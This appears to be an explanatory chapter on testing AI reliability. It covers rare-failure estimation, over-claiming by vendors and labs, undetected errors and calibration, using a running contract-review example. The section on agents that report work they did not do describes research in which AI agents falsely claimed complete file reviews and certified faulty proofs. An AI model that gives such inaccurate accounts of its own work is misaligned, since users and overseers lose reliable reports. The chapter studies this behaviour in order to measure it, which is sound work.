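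These arguments don't set a fixed number beyond which testing is useless. Twenty years after their original paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) objected in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* to readers who had taken such a number from it. Cheaper computers had made much longer tests possible. Longer tests still leave doubt about the test itself, including whether the program that judges the results is always right. An AI developer can run a model on millions of prompts, but someone or something must judge the answers, and a judge that is wrong once in a thousand cases can't confirm a failure rate of one in a million. The contract firm will run out of the lawyer's time long before it runs out of computing power.

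The argument seems to apply at least as strongly to AI models. It depends on how much a record without failures can show, whatever is inside the program. Since nobody fully understands how a large model works, there is also less basis for the strong prior beliefs that could reduce the need for testing.

### Forecasting rare failures from smaller samples

Since 2025, researchers have tried to get more information from each test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates the probability that a model would fail on each query, instead of recording only whether it failed. A query that produces a bad answer once in 10,000 runs will look safe in a single run, but it is more dangerous than one that does so once in a billion.

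Their method takes the ten test queries with the highest probabilities of failure. On a suitable scale, these probabilities lie close to a straight line when plotted against how rare such queries are. Extending the line forecasts the highest probability of failure in a much larger set of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is impressive for a test a hundredth of the size, and it could warn a developer of a problem before release. But it would be little use to the contract firm, whose purchase depends on the difference between 1% and 2%.

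The forecast assumes that the test queries come from the same source as the later ones and include the kinds that cause the worst failures. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) describes what happens when the test misses those kinds. Suppose one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts would probably contain no such prompt, but ten billion prompts in use would contain about a hundred. The model's responses to the ordinary prompts in the test may not reveal the problem.

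Schwarzer and Niekum found that the forecast of the highest risk was too low for all eleven models they tested on real user prompts labelled as toxic. They propose training models to make rare failures easier to predict from common ones. This training cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings, but a buyer can't apply it to a finished product.

Another approach, importance sampling, is to draw outputs from a version of the model altered to fail more often, then correct for the alteration. Researchers divide each failure's weight by how many times likelier the alteration made it. If 50 of 500 outputs are failures, and each failure was 1,000 times likelier than in the original model, the estimated failure rate is 50/500 divided by 1,000, or one in 10,000.

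In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used this method to estimate rates of harmful answers as low as around one in 10,000. They used 500 samples, 10 to 20 times fewer than ordinary testing needs. They found that harmless rewording of a request could change the rate by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one wording may be badly wrong for another. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability of events as rare as one in a billion. For one type of event rarer than one in ten million, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. They worked with small models and fixed prompts, and they had to specify each event in advance. Both methods need access to the model's internal parameters, which buyers of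 commercial systems rarely have.

The altered model must also fail in the same ways as the original. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested this on programming tasks. When the sampled failures included few of the original model's failures, importance sampling gave estimates far below the true rate, or far above it if a single rare failure turned up.

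Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, concentrate on difficult inputs without changing the model. They wanted to measure success rates as high as 99.999%, which would take about ten million runs to estimate reasonably precisely with ordinary testing. Using arithmetic problems with interchangeable names and numbers, they found that failures clustered around certain inputs. For one model and one type of problem, 82% of the failures involved the fraction 2/7. By testing such inputs more often and reweighting the results, they needed up to 156 times fewer runs. They also found that, of two models with success rates above 99.9% on one type of problem, one failed 2.4 times as often as the other. But they left out combinations of model and problem that produced too few failures to analyse, which are the cases where a buyer would most want to know the failure rate.

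All of these methods reduce the work needed to measure a failure that someone has defined and can recognise, but none can show that a model is free of failures nobody thought to look for.

The firm can test difficult inputs more heavily without any access to the model. Suppose 20% of its contracts are scans, and the lawyer reads 100 scanned and 100 typed ones. The agent is wrong on six of the scanned contracts and none of the typed ones. Weighting the two groups by their real shares gives an estimated failure rate of 1.2%, below the firm's limit of 1.96%. But even with no failures in 100 typed contracts, the true failure rate on typed contracts could be almost 3%, which would put the overall rate above the limit even if the agent never failed on a scan. The lawyer would have to read more typed contracts before the firm could rely on the agent to handle all its contracts unchecked.

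## Over-claiming and its causes

Making a claim takes far less work than testing it, so many claims go beyond their evidence. For example, the managers may need to have a lawyer read hundreds of contracts to check a figure that the vendor can print in one line of an advertisement.

Over-claiming means stating more than the available evidence supports, whatever the speaker intends. A sales manager who sincerely claims that an agent is 95% accurate because of one good demonstration is over-claiming, and so is an AI agent that reports a job as finished after skipping half of it. An over-claim can turn out to be true. Even if a later test confirms the sales manager's figure, one demonstration was not enough evidence for it.

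Over-claiming differs from lying, which depends on what the speaker believes. Outsiders can rarely tell which over-claims are lies, but they can often compare a claim with its evidence. Over-claiming also differs from honest error. Suppose the vendor's answer key contained mistakes that nobody had reason to suspect. The published figure would be wrong, but it would match the vendor's evidence. It would become an over-claim if the vendor learned of the mistakes and kept advertising the figure.

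Praise such as "world-class contract intelligence" is too vague for any evidence to support or refute. Some remarks fall between vague praise and testable claims. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, on when people will say that artificial general intelligence arrived: "I think it might be about this model". Brockman hedged, and people disagree about what the term means, so no test could show whether he is right. But many readers will take the remark to mean that the model, GPT-6 Astra, can learn and reason like a person, which is a claim that needs evidence.

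A company may also have good evidence that it has not published. The fairest test of its claim is then the evidence it could produce if asked. Until it produces that evidence, a buyer cannot tell whether the claim is well supported or a guess.

### Which part of the claim goes too far

An over-claim usually stretches one particular part of a claim. The contract agent could give rise to at least five kinds.

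| Part stretched | What the evidence shows | What the advertisement says |
|---|---|---|
| The task | The agent finds missing standard clauses | It "reviews contracts" |
| The cases | It was right on 95% of short, typed contracts | It is right on 95% of contracts |
| The configuration | The test used a larger model than the product does | The product achieved the result |
| The comparison | It beat two trainees who had ten minutes per contract | It "outperforms lawyers" |
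| The credit | It flagged 40 possible gaps, and a lawyer picked out the five real ones | It "found five gaps" |

Comparisons can go wrong even when every score is correct. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compares results for seven models that METR measured with both versions 1.0 and 1.1 of its time-horizon test. On a logarithmic scale, the differences between models were about 21% larger on the new version (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%). Anyone who combines old and new scores to show how fast AI is improving may therefore mistake part of the change in the test for progress.

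Costa also found that 52 of the 71 quantitative results in a sample of evidence about AI progress came from that one METR programme. The sample doesn't cover all the evidence, but it shows how a writer could cite many results for a trend with little independent confirmation.

### Publishing the best of many results

A developer can over-claim without misreporting any test results. Suppose a model would answer 70% of all possible questions of some kind correctly, and its developer tests it on 500 of them. The standard error of the score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about 2 percentage points. Now suppose the developer tests ten equally good variants of the model, each on its own 500 questions. Some will score above 70% by luck and others below. The highest of ten such scores is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true rate, so a developer that publishes only the highest score will report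 about 73%.

| Equally good variants tested | Average amount by which the best score exceeds 70% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 1.2 points |
| 5 | 2.4 points |
| 10 | 3.2 points |
| 27 | 4.1 points |
| 100 | 5.1 points |

The bonus is smaller if all the variants answer the same 500 questions, because an easy set then raises every score together, leaving the developer a narrower range of scores to choose from. If the correlation between the variants' scores were 0.75, the bonus would halve. Real variants also differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead may be real. Testing the winner again on fresh questions would remove the part due to luck.

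Developers can also try several prompts, scoring rules or benchmarks and report whichever result looks best. The contract vendor's agent found 190 of 200 missing clauses. If that was the best of ten attempts with different prompts, each on a fresh set of 200, the agent's true rate could easily be about 92%. It would then overlook eight of every hundred missing clauses instead of five, which would cost the firm an extra 15,000 dollars per hundred. The vendor's figure of 190 would be accurate, but the managers could not tell from it that there had been nine other attempts.

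### The Leaderboard Illusion

Selection of this kind was the subject of a public dispute in April 2025 over Chatbot Arena, then the best-known ranking of language models. Visitors to the site type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical method uses the votes to score each model, adjusting for the strength of its opponents.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported that Chatbot Arena let some companies test several unreleased variants privately and publish only the score of the one they chose to release. Between January and March 2025, the researchers identified 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, 10 from Google, and none from academic laboratories.

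To see how much private testing could raise a score, researchers submitted two identical copies of a small model without telling the site they were identical. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The researchers also submitted two different variants of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

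Singh and colleagues also argue that a company with more models on the site sees more of the requests users make there and can train on them. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the site's data. In an experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but had limited benefit on other tasks.

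Arena, the organisation that runs the leaderboard, rejected much of this. It replied that any developer may test as many variants as capacity allows, and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. It said the margins of error of the two identical copies overlap, so the difference between them was noise. It also said the training experiment does not show what would happen with human voters, because ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge.

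The two sides disagreed most about the size of the effect. The paper's simulated figures are inconsistent. A summary gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from testing 20. Arena replied that the simulated numbers depend on a spread the researchers chose arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and expected the gain to shrink to nothing as new users voted.

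Arena is right that the two identical copies differed by no more than chance would allow, but picking the highest-scoring variant favours those that scored well by chance. The margins on those scores, about 21 points either way, imply a standard error of nearly 11. With that standard error, the best of 27 equally good variants would score about 21 points too high on average. Arena's lower figure of 11 points is compatible with this, because 3,000 votes would make each score more precise. Even that could move a model up two or three places, if models are spaced as closely as they were around the two copies.

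The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that Arena's first response did not address companies' ability to submit dozens of models and publish only the highest-scoring one. In a longer reply, Arena promised to mark a score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in, if the developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel. That would solve most of the statistical problem, but readers would still not learn how the unpublished models had scored.

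Both parties had an interest in the outcome. Arena was defending its own product, and several of the researchers disclosed that they worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

### Claims that AI cannot do something

Over-claiming can also make AI look worse than it is. The claim "AI cannot diagnose patients" is too broad if the only evidence is that one model failed in one configuration.

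Gringras and Salahshoor, who audited 18,574 papers, measured how far the tested models lagged behind the best ones then available. They used an index that combines many benchmarks and scores GPT-5 at 150. The median paper's best model was 10.45 points behind, which is more than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The 10.45 figure assumes that testing took place 180 days before publication if a paper doesn't state a test date. Other assumptions gave medians from 3.83 to 14.84 points, and the median among papers that do state a date was 3.52.

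Readers often can't see this lag, because 52.5% of the abstracts generalise to "AI" and only 21.2% of the full texts on reasoning models report whether reasoning was turned on. The odds that an abstract generalises this way rose by about 23% with each year of publication.

The audit found no evidence that pessimistic papers relied more on outdated models than other papers did, even though testing an old model is a good way to find failures. Papers with negative conclusions tested models slightly closer to the best available, by 0.29 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

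Generalising does more damage to a negative conclusion than to a positive one, because one model's success is enough to show that AI can do a task. The 52.5% therefore includes some harmless generalisations. It also includes claims that researchers supported by testing several leading models, because the audit did not grade the strength of that support.

Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that they did not repeat any experiment with a newer model, so they do not know whether any conclusion would change. They also note that a conclusion is not necessarily wrong because the model tested was far behind the best one. Their search probably found only about 60% of the relevant papers in the two subject areas where they checked. An AI model did most of the classification, and the estimate of 52.5% would have been 50.2% or 58.6% if they had relied on only one or the other of their two human coders.

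They also don't show why researchers write this way. Some may believe that the model they tested represents AI in general. Others may be following the usual style for abstracts or hoping for attention.

### GPT-5 and the Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of unsolved problems, which another mathematician, Thomas Bloom, tracks on a website. In October 2025, according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, the mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten Erdős problems "listed as open" and made significant partial progress on eleven others. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, then wrote that it had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems".

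Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found published papers that already solved the problems, and "open" on the website meant only that Bloom did not know of a solution. Nusca (2025), in *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*, reports that Demis Hassabis, head of the rival company Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing. Weil deleted the post, and OpenAI staff who had spread the claim apologised.

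Sellke's wording was defensible, because the site listed the problems as open. The error was to restate "listed as open" as "previously unsolved", which credited GPT-5 with solving problems when it had only found solutions that other people had published. Finding them was still an achievement, since an expert who maintains a list of these problems had missed the papers. Bloom called GPT-5's ability to search the literature "already useful and impressive enough".

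AI models have since produced new proofs, but Weil's post was still an over-claim because it described what GPT-5 had done in October 2025. The Decoder reported that in May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. AI systems later proved much more famous results, some in a form that a computer can check line by line. Anyone who concluded from the episode with Weil's post that AI could only look up other people's proofs was also making an unsupported claim, which the Erdős result contradicted about seven months later.

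### The enzyme system credited to Claude

The second dispute is less clearly settled. On 23 September 2026 Anthropic, the company behind Claude, published *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*. The system is in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria, beside repeated sequences that resemble those of CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists adapted for editing genes. According to the announcement, Claude found it "with only high-level direction from our scientists", and its function was still unknown.

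About 950 Claude agents searched DNA databases for 21 hours. They identified 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed them to 20 for further study, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026). Human scientists did the laboratory work.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, had studied the same enzymes for four years. The Irish Times (2026) reports in *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* that the Copenhagen team had shared its unpublished research with Claude. Anthropic answered that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not see them. *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) quotes Mestre calling the result "essentially the same finding". Mestre did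 not allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

The easier part of the dispute is whether the system was new. The Copenhagen work was unpublished, so Anthropic could reasonably call the system new to the scientific literature, even though other scientists already knew of it. If Claude had no access to that work, reaching the same result as a specialist team is good evidence of ability, regardless of who found it first.

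The claim about credit is harder to judge. "High-level direction" could mean asking the agents to find something interesting in a database, or telling them which family of enzymes to examine and what an interesting neighbour would look like. The second would leave Claude much less to discover. The announcement also describes a way of working in which agents "collaborate with humans in every step of the process", which fits either reading. A complete record of the instructions, with a note of who chose the 20 candidates, would show how much people contributed. Outsiders have good reason to believe that Claude did much of the searching, but until they can examine such a record, they have less reason to believe that it needed little guidance.

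### What consumer-protection law requires

Under US law, an advertiser who makes a factual claim about a product must have a reasonable basis for it at the time. This test is roughly the same as the one in the definition of over-claiming, and it does not require proof that the company meant to deceive. Courts and regulators usually don't act against vague praise.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, applied this rule to Workado, a company that sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. According to the FTC's complaint of April 2025, independent testing found that the tool was right only 53% of the time on general-purpose text, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The complaint alleges that Workado said it had trained the model on a wide range of writing, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but that the model could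 effectively classify only academic text. The over-claim was thus about which kinds of text the tool could handle, as with the contract vendor that didn't mention scanned files.

The FTC finalized its order against Workado in August 2025. Workado may not advertise how well such a product works unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes the claim. It must keep that evidence, notify customers of the settlement and report to the FTC on its compliance.

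Texas had brought a similar case in 2024 against Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises patients' records for hospital staff. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000, where a hallucination is a statement the model made up. The state's attorney general said this figure was probably inaccurate, but did not publish a measured rate to compare it with. Pieces denied wrongdoing and maintained that its figure was right. The settlement imposed no fine, but Pieces agreed to explain what any such figure means and how the company calculated it.

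To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 100,000 summaries contains a severe hallucination, as the company claimed, someone would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe hallucinations. At five minutes each, that is 25,000 hours of work. Automated checks could reduce the work, but the company would then have to show how many hallucinations those checks miss. It would also have to define "severe", since a narrow enough definition can make almost any rate look low.

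Later cases concern safety more than accuracy. In October 2026, according to Tech Policy Press, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it falsely presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children. OpenAI points to its protections for young users. "Safe" is harder to test than "98% accurate" because the court must first decide what "safe" meant.

Legal action also comes after customers have already relied on a claim, as they had with Workado's figure, and an order against one company does not show whether its competitors' products are accurate. If the contract firm's purchase agreement also records the vendor's accuracy claim and the test behind it, the firm will not have to depend on a regulator to act.

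### The costs of claiming too much and too little

The most direct harm from over-claiming is misuse. A publisher who believed the 98% figure might reject a writer's article because the detector labeled it AI-written. At 53% accuracy, the detector would be wrong about 47 of every 100 articles, and the writers would have no easy way to prove their innocence. The contract firm would have missing clauses that nobody knew about.

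Over-claiming also makes later, better-supported claims harder to believe. After the Erdős episode, mathematicians had reason to doubt OpenAI's later announcements, including the true one about the 1946 conjecture. Companies that report carefully also lose out, because buyers who can't tell their figures from inflated ones will discount both.

Policy can go wrong by overestimating or underestimating what AI can do. Gringras and Salahshoor imagine a buyer of school software who hears that "AI shows promise in tutoring" and a policy adviser who reads that language models struggle with legal reasoning. The buyer may pay for a product that resembles the tested one only in name, and the adviser may see no need for rules on AI legal advice. These examples are plausible, but the audit did not trace any particular claim from a paper to a decision.

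Some people respond to these costs by hedging everything, which also does harm. Suppose the vendor had solid evidence that its agent was right on 99% of typed contracts, but its lawyers let it say only that the agent "may assist with review" and that users should verify all output. The managers would keep checking every contract by hand. At the firm's prices, they would lose an average saving of 49 dollars on each, or 490,000 dollars over 10,000 contracts. A blanket warning also hides the difference between typed contracts and scanned ones, where the agent is wrong a fifth of the time. Staff who see the warning on every report will soon stop reading it.

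Understatement can be dangerous, too. If a developer plays down what its model can do in computer security, network defenders will prepare for weaker attackers than they will face.

Hedging is also a poor remedy because most over-claims lack detail, and a weaker verb does not add any. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that two sentences in a paper's methods section could state the exact model version, the kind of capability claimed and whether reasoning was on. The contract vendor could write: "In March 2026, version 3.2 found 190 of 200 missing clauses in short, typed contracts. We tested one configuration and no scanned files." That is more useful to the firm than "95% accurate" or "may assist with review", and managers can see from it which files they still have to test themselves.

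## Failures that are hard to detect

The agent will sometimes be wrong, however carefully the vendor words its claim, and the harm to the firm depends on whether anyone notices in time. An overlooked liability cap takes a few minutes to deal with if a lawyer spots it the same afternoon, but it costs 5,000 dollars if the firm first learns of the mistake during a lawsuit three years later.

### Detectability

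Detectability is the probability that a given check, done with given resources, will catch a failure before it does harm. Calling an error "undetectable" therefore means little without specifying who is checking, how, and with how much time and money. A manager who reads only the agent's report has almost no chance of noticing the overlooked cap. A trainee who searches the contract for the word "liability" will notice within minutes if the word never appears, but may miss an amendment on page 80 that deletes the cap. A lawyer who reads every page will probably notice either way, but that takes as much work as doing the review by hand.

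Some failures, such as a crash or a refusal, are visible to anyone, and the user loses only a little time before finding another way to do the work. In a silent failure, the output looks like a success, as with a fluent wrong answer or a summary that leaves out a step. Omissions are especially hard to notice because the reader has to know what should have been there. The same failure can also be visible to one person and silent to another. A pharmacist may see at once that a chatbot has given ten times the right dose, while the patient doesn't notice the error.

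Opacity makes it hard to tell why a system produced an output, which is a different problem from failing to notice that the output is wrong. A model that suddenly prints gibberish may be completely opaque, but nobody will mistake the gibberish for an answer. When a spreadsheet total leaves out the last row, anyone who clicks on the cell can see the cause, yet the error may go unnoticed for years because nobody checks.

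### The undetected error rate

Let e be the share of outputs that are wrong, and d the share of those errors that a check catches. The undetected error rate, the share of all outputs that are wrong and pass the check, is

> e(1 − d)

Suppose one tool is wrong 10% of the time and its users catch 90% of the errors, so 1% of its outputs contain errors that no one catches. A second tool is wrong only 5% of the time, but its users catch 60% of the errors, so 2% do. A buyer who compared only accuracy would choose the second tool and get twice as many undetected errors. The first tool does create more work, since its users must redo 9% of the outputs instead of 3%.

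The share of errors that go undetected may change as the error rate falls. If a developer's improvements mostly remove the obvious errors, the remaining ones will be harder to spot, and the rate of undetected errors will fall by less than you would expect from the accuracy figures.

A check also costs money. If K is its cost per contract, and staff redo by hand every contract in which it finds an error, the firm's expected gain per contract is

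> (1 − e)B − e(1 − d)C − K

where B is the 100 dollars a correct review saves and C the 5,000 dollars an overlooked clause costs. With no check, the 95%-accurate agent loses the firm 155 dollars per contract, which is why it fell short of the threshold for unchecked use. Suppose a trainee can check each report for 30 dollars and catches 80% of the agent's errors. The undetected error rate falls from 5% to 1%, and the firm now gains 95 − 50 − 30 = 15 dollars per contract.

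That margin is thin, and the gain disappears if the trainee catches fewer than 74% of the errors or wrongly sends back more than about 16% of the correct reports. A better agent needs the check less, and if its error rate were below 0.75%, the errors the trainee catches would cost the firm less than the trainee does.

The firm can't calculate d from its records, because they contain only the errors that somebody caught. If the trainee found 40 errors last year, the agent may have made 50 or 400. The managers could estimate d by planting errors. They would take 50 contracts known to lack a clause, alter the agent's reports to list the contracts as complete, and mix those reports in with the trainee's other work. If the trainee caught 40 of the 50, the estimate of d would be 80%, but the standard error would be nearly 6 percentage points, so the true figure could easily be below 74%. Planted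 errors may also be easier to find than real ones, so a lawyer should reread some of the reports that the trainee passed.

### Agents that report work they did not do

When an agent skips part of a long job, the user may have only the agent's own account of what it did. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measured how accurate such accounts are. Its test suite, OverclaimBench, has five file-review tasks: turning a software team's backlog of 519 documents into a plan, vetting 240 mathematical proofs, and three reviews of computer code with 100 to 221 files each. The researchers planted one to four defects in each task's files, such as a fraud alarm with its response switched off.

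They ran 12 models 20 times on each task. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs. The eight proprietary models ran in their makers' software, and the four openly available models ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers. They asked each agent to explain the scope of its review, and nothing in the instructions pressured it to lie. Each collection was short enough for any of the proprietary models to take in at once, so those models could have read everything.

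The researchers used a program to determine which files an agent had read. They first listed the lines that appear in only one file of a collection. The program counted a file as "touched" if the agent's tools returned at least one of its unique lines to the agent or to a subagent (a helper to which the agent had delegated work). The file's name alone did not count. One unique line was enough even if the file was long.

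Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs (67.9%). For each of those runs, an AI judge, Claude Opus 4.8, compared the agent's final report with the list of untouched files and put the report into one of three categories.

| Outcome | Runs | Share of planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Admitted a gap | 152 | 76.8% |
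| Left the gap unmentioned | 213 | 42.0% |
| Falsely claimed a full review | 409 | 58.2% |

Smyth and colleagues count a report as misleading if it falsely claimed a full review or did not mention that the review was incomplete. By that definition, 80.4% of the incomplete runs were misleading, ranging from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one proof, reported reading all 240 in full, and missed all three faulty ones. Other reports were misleading without containing a false statement. GPT-5.6-terra reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of a payments program, which was true, but it had never opened 85 of them.

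Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that touched every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more defects, but their users had a warning. Across all runs, agents missed 1,702 defects, only 367 of them in runs whose reports admitted a gap, so a user who relied on the report alone would have had no warning about the other 78%.

The ratio of 1.8 does not show that false claims cause missed defects. Most of the difference probably comes from how much the agents read. They reported a defect 83.2% of the time when all the evidence for it had reached them, and 1.8% otherwise. The ratio also pools five tasks of unequal difficulty. For instance, admissions were more common in the proof review, where the defects were harder to find.

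In a further 1,200 runs with six of the models, the researchers either required or prohibited subagents. Requiring them reduced the share of reviews that were incomplete from 57% to 32.5%, but raised the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading from 80.7% to 93.8%. The product of these two shares, e(1 − d), is the share of all runs that ended in a misleading report, and it fell from 46% to 30.5%. Delegation therefore helped users overall, even though they were less likely to learn of any gap that remained.

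The program produced the figure of 67.9%, but the split between honest and misleading reports depends on the AI judge. A separate AI judgment determined whether each report had identified each defect. When the researchers had the judge classify every incomplete run eight times, all eight verdicts agreed in 91.1% of cases. Most of the disagreements were about whether a report had made a false claim or only failed to mention the gap. This agreement shows that the judge is consistent, but not that it is right, since it could make the same mistake all eight times.

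The rates should not be applied to agents' work in general. Smyth and colleagues built large collections with scattered evidence because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They refined the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the comparison between models. They also withhold the test files to keep future models from training on them, so other researchers need permission to repeat the test exactly. Even so, the study shows that an agent's statement about its own thoroughness can be false when nobody has given it a reason to lie.

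Even an agent that opens a file may not check what is in it. When the researchers gave a model one faulty proof to sign off, in some runs it wrote the correct version of the faulty step and then certified the proof. The model may have recognised a familiar argument and reproduced the usual version instead of examining the one on the page. An agent reviewing contracts could make a similar mistake with a clause that looks standard except for one unusual word.

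The firm could ask the vendor for a log of the pages that reached the model and use a simple program to compare it with the length of each contract. This would cost almost nothing and would catch unread pages, but not misread ones. Many models also write out their reasoning as they work, but research by the UK's AI Security Institute, including *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), indicates that visible reasoning is becoming less useful for oversight.

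### Confidence as a warning signal

A model's errors would be easier to find if it indicated when it was unsure. Model calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A well-calibrated model is right about 90% of the time when it states 90% confidence. Model calibration differs from calibrated trust, which is a property of the user rather than the model.

Researchers often summarise calibration with the expected calibration error. They group answers by stated confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

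> expected calibration error = sum over groups of (group's share of answers) × |accuracy − confidence|

Suppose the contract agent attaches a confidence to each of 1,000 reports, of which 950 are right.

| Stated confidence | Reports | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 800 | 784 | 98% | 1 point |
| 90% | 150 | 135 | 90% | 0 points |
| 80% | 50 | 31 | 62% | 18 points |

The expected calibration error is 0.80 × 1 + 0.15 × 0 + 0.05 × 18, or 1.7 points. By redoing the 200 contracts with less confident reports, staff would catch 34 of the 50 errors. But the managers could still lose money by accepting the other 800 unchecked. If the agent were right on 99% of those, as it states, the firm would gain an average of 49 dollars on each. It is actually right on 98%, so the firm loses an average of 2 dollars on each. At the firm's prices, the one-point gap in this largest group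 therefore matters more than the 18-point gap in the smallest.

A model can also be perfectly calibrated and give no useful warning. If the agent stated 95% confidence in every report and was right on 95% of them, its calibration error would be zero, but its stated confidence would not help staff decide which reports to reread.

Testers can ask a model the same question many times and see how often its answers agree, instead of asking how confident it is. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) examined this method using 265,000 answers, with 50 attempts at each question. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Ding reports high agreement in 77% of the results, and the answer was wrong in 48% of those. Agreement can come from a shared bias or a memorised shortcut as easily as from knowledge, so it is a poor substitute for measured accuracy.

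A model can also abstain by answering "I don't know", which makes a silent failure visible, but models often guess instead. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a two-part explanation. The first part concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Some facts, such as strangers' birthdays, follow no learnable pattern. The researchers show mathematically that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. They also argue that such a model should be fairly well calibrated, so pretraining alone does not explain why finished models bluff.

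Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A model with probability p of being right earns p points on average by guessing and none by abstaining, so guessing never lowers its expected score. Kalai and colleagues imagine a model A that indicates when it is uncertain and never makes anything up, and a similar model B that always guesses. Model B scores higher, so developers who train models to do well on such tests will tend to produce models like B. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists several leading benchmarks that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam.

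A penalty for wrong answers would reduce the incentive to guess. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses m points, the threshold for unchecked reliance also applies to guessing, with B = 1 and C = m. Guessing then raises the expected score only when p is above m/(1 + m), whereas without a penalty it does so whenever there is any chance of being right. If the penalty is 50 points, matching the ratio of the contract firm's loss to its saving, a model should answer only when it is more than 98% sure. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to change their scoring, because a few special tests for made-up answers will not outweigh the many tests that reward guessing.

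Their argument explains why models would guess, but it doesn't establish how much of the guessing comes from grading. Training experiments show at least that rewards affect how often models guess. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), researchers rewarded a small model, Qwen3-8B, for either answering correctly or admitting uncertainty. On one set of factual questions, the model then abstained 55.2% of the time, and its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. Across all the questions, it was right on about 18%, wrong on 27% and abstained on the rest, so it gave far fewer wrong answers than before but also slightly fewer right ones. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that moderate rewards for abstaining reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger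 models.

Rewarding a model for abstaining can also make it abstain too often. A model that answered "I don't know" for every contract would make no undetected errors but would be useless, so a buyer needs to know how often a model abstains as well as how often it is right when it answers.

### When a computer can check the answer

For a few kinds of output, a computer can find practically every error. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. The proof is 17 million lines long, but nobody had to read it all to establish that it is correct, because it is written in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes such formal proofs as checked exhaustively,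 down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic.

The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.) Dozens of people had run the code through Lean without errors. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 parts of the proof passed and that it depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, so it contains no hidden assumptions. One independently written checker checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

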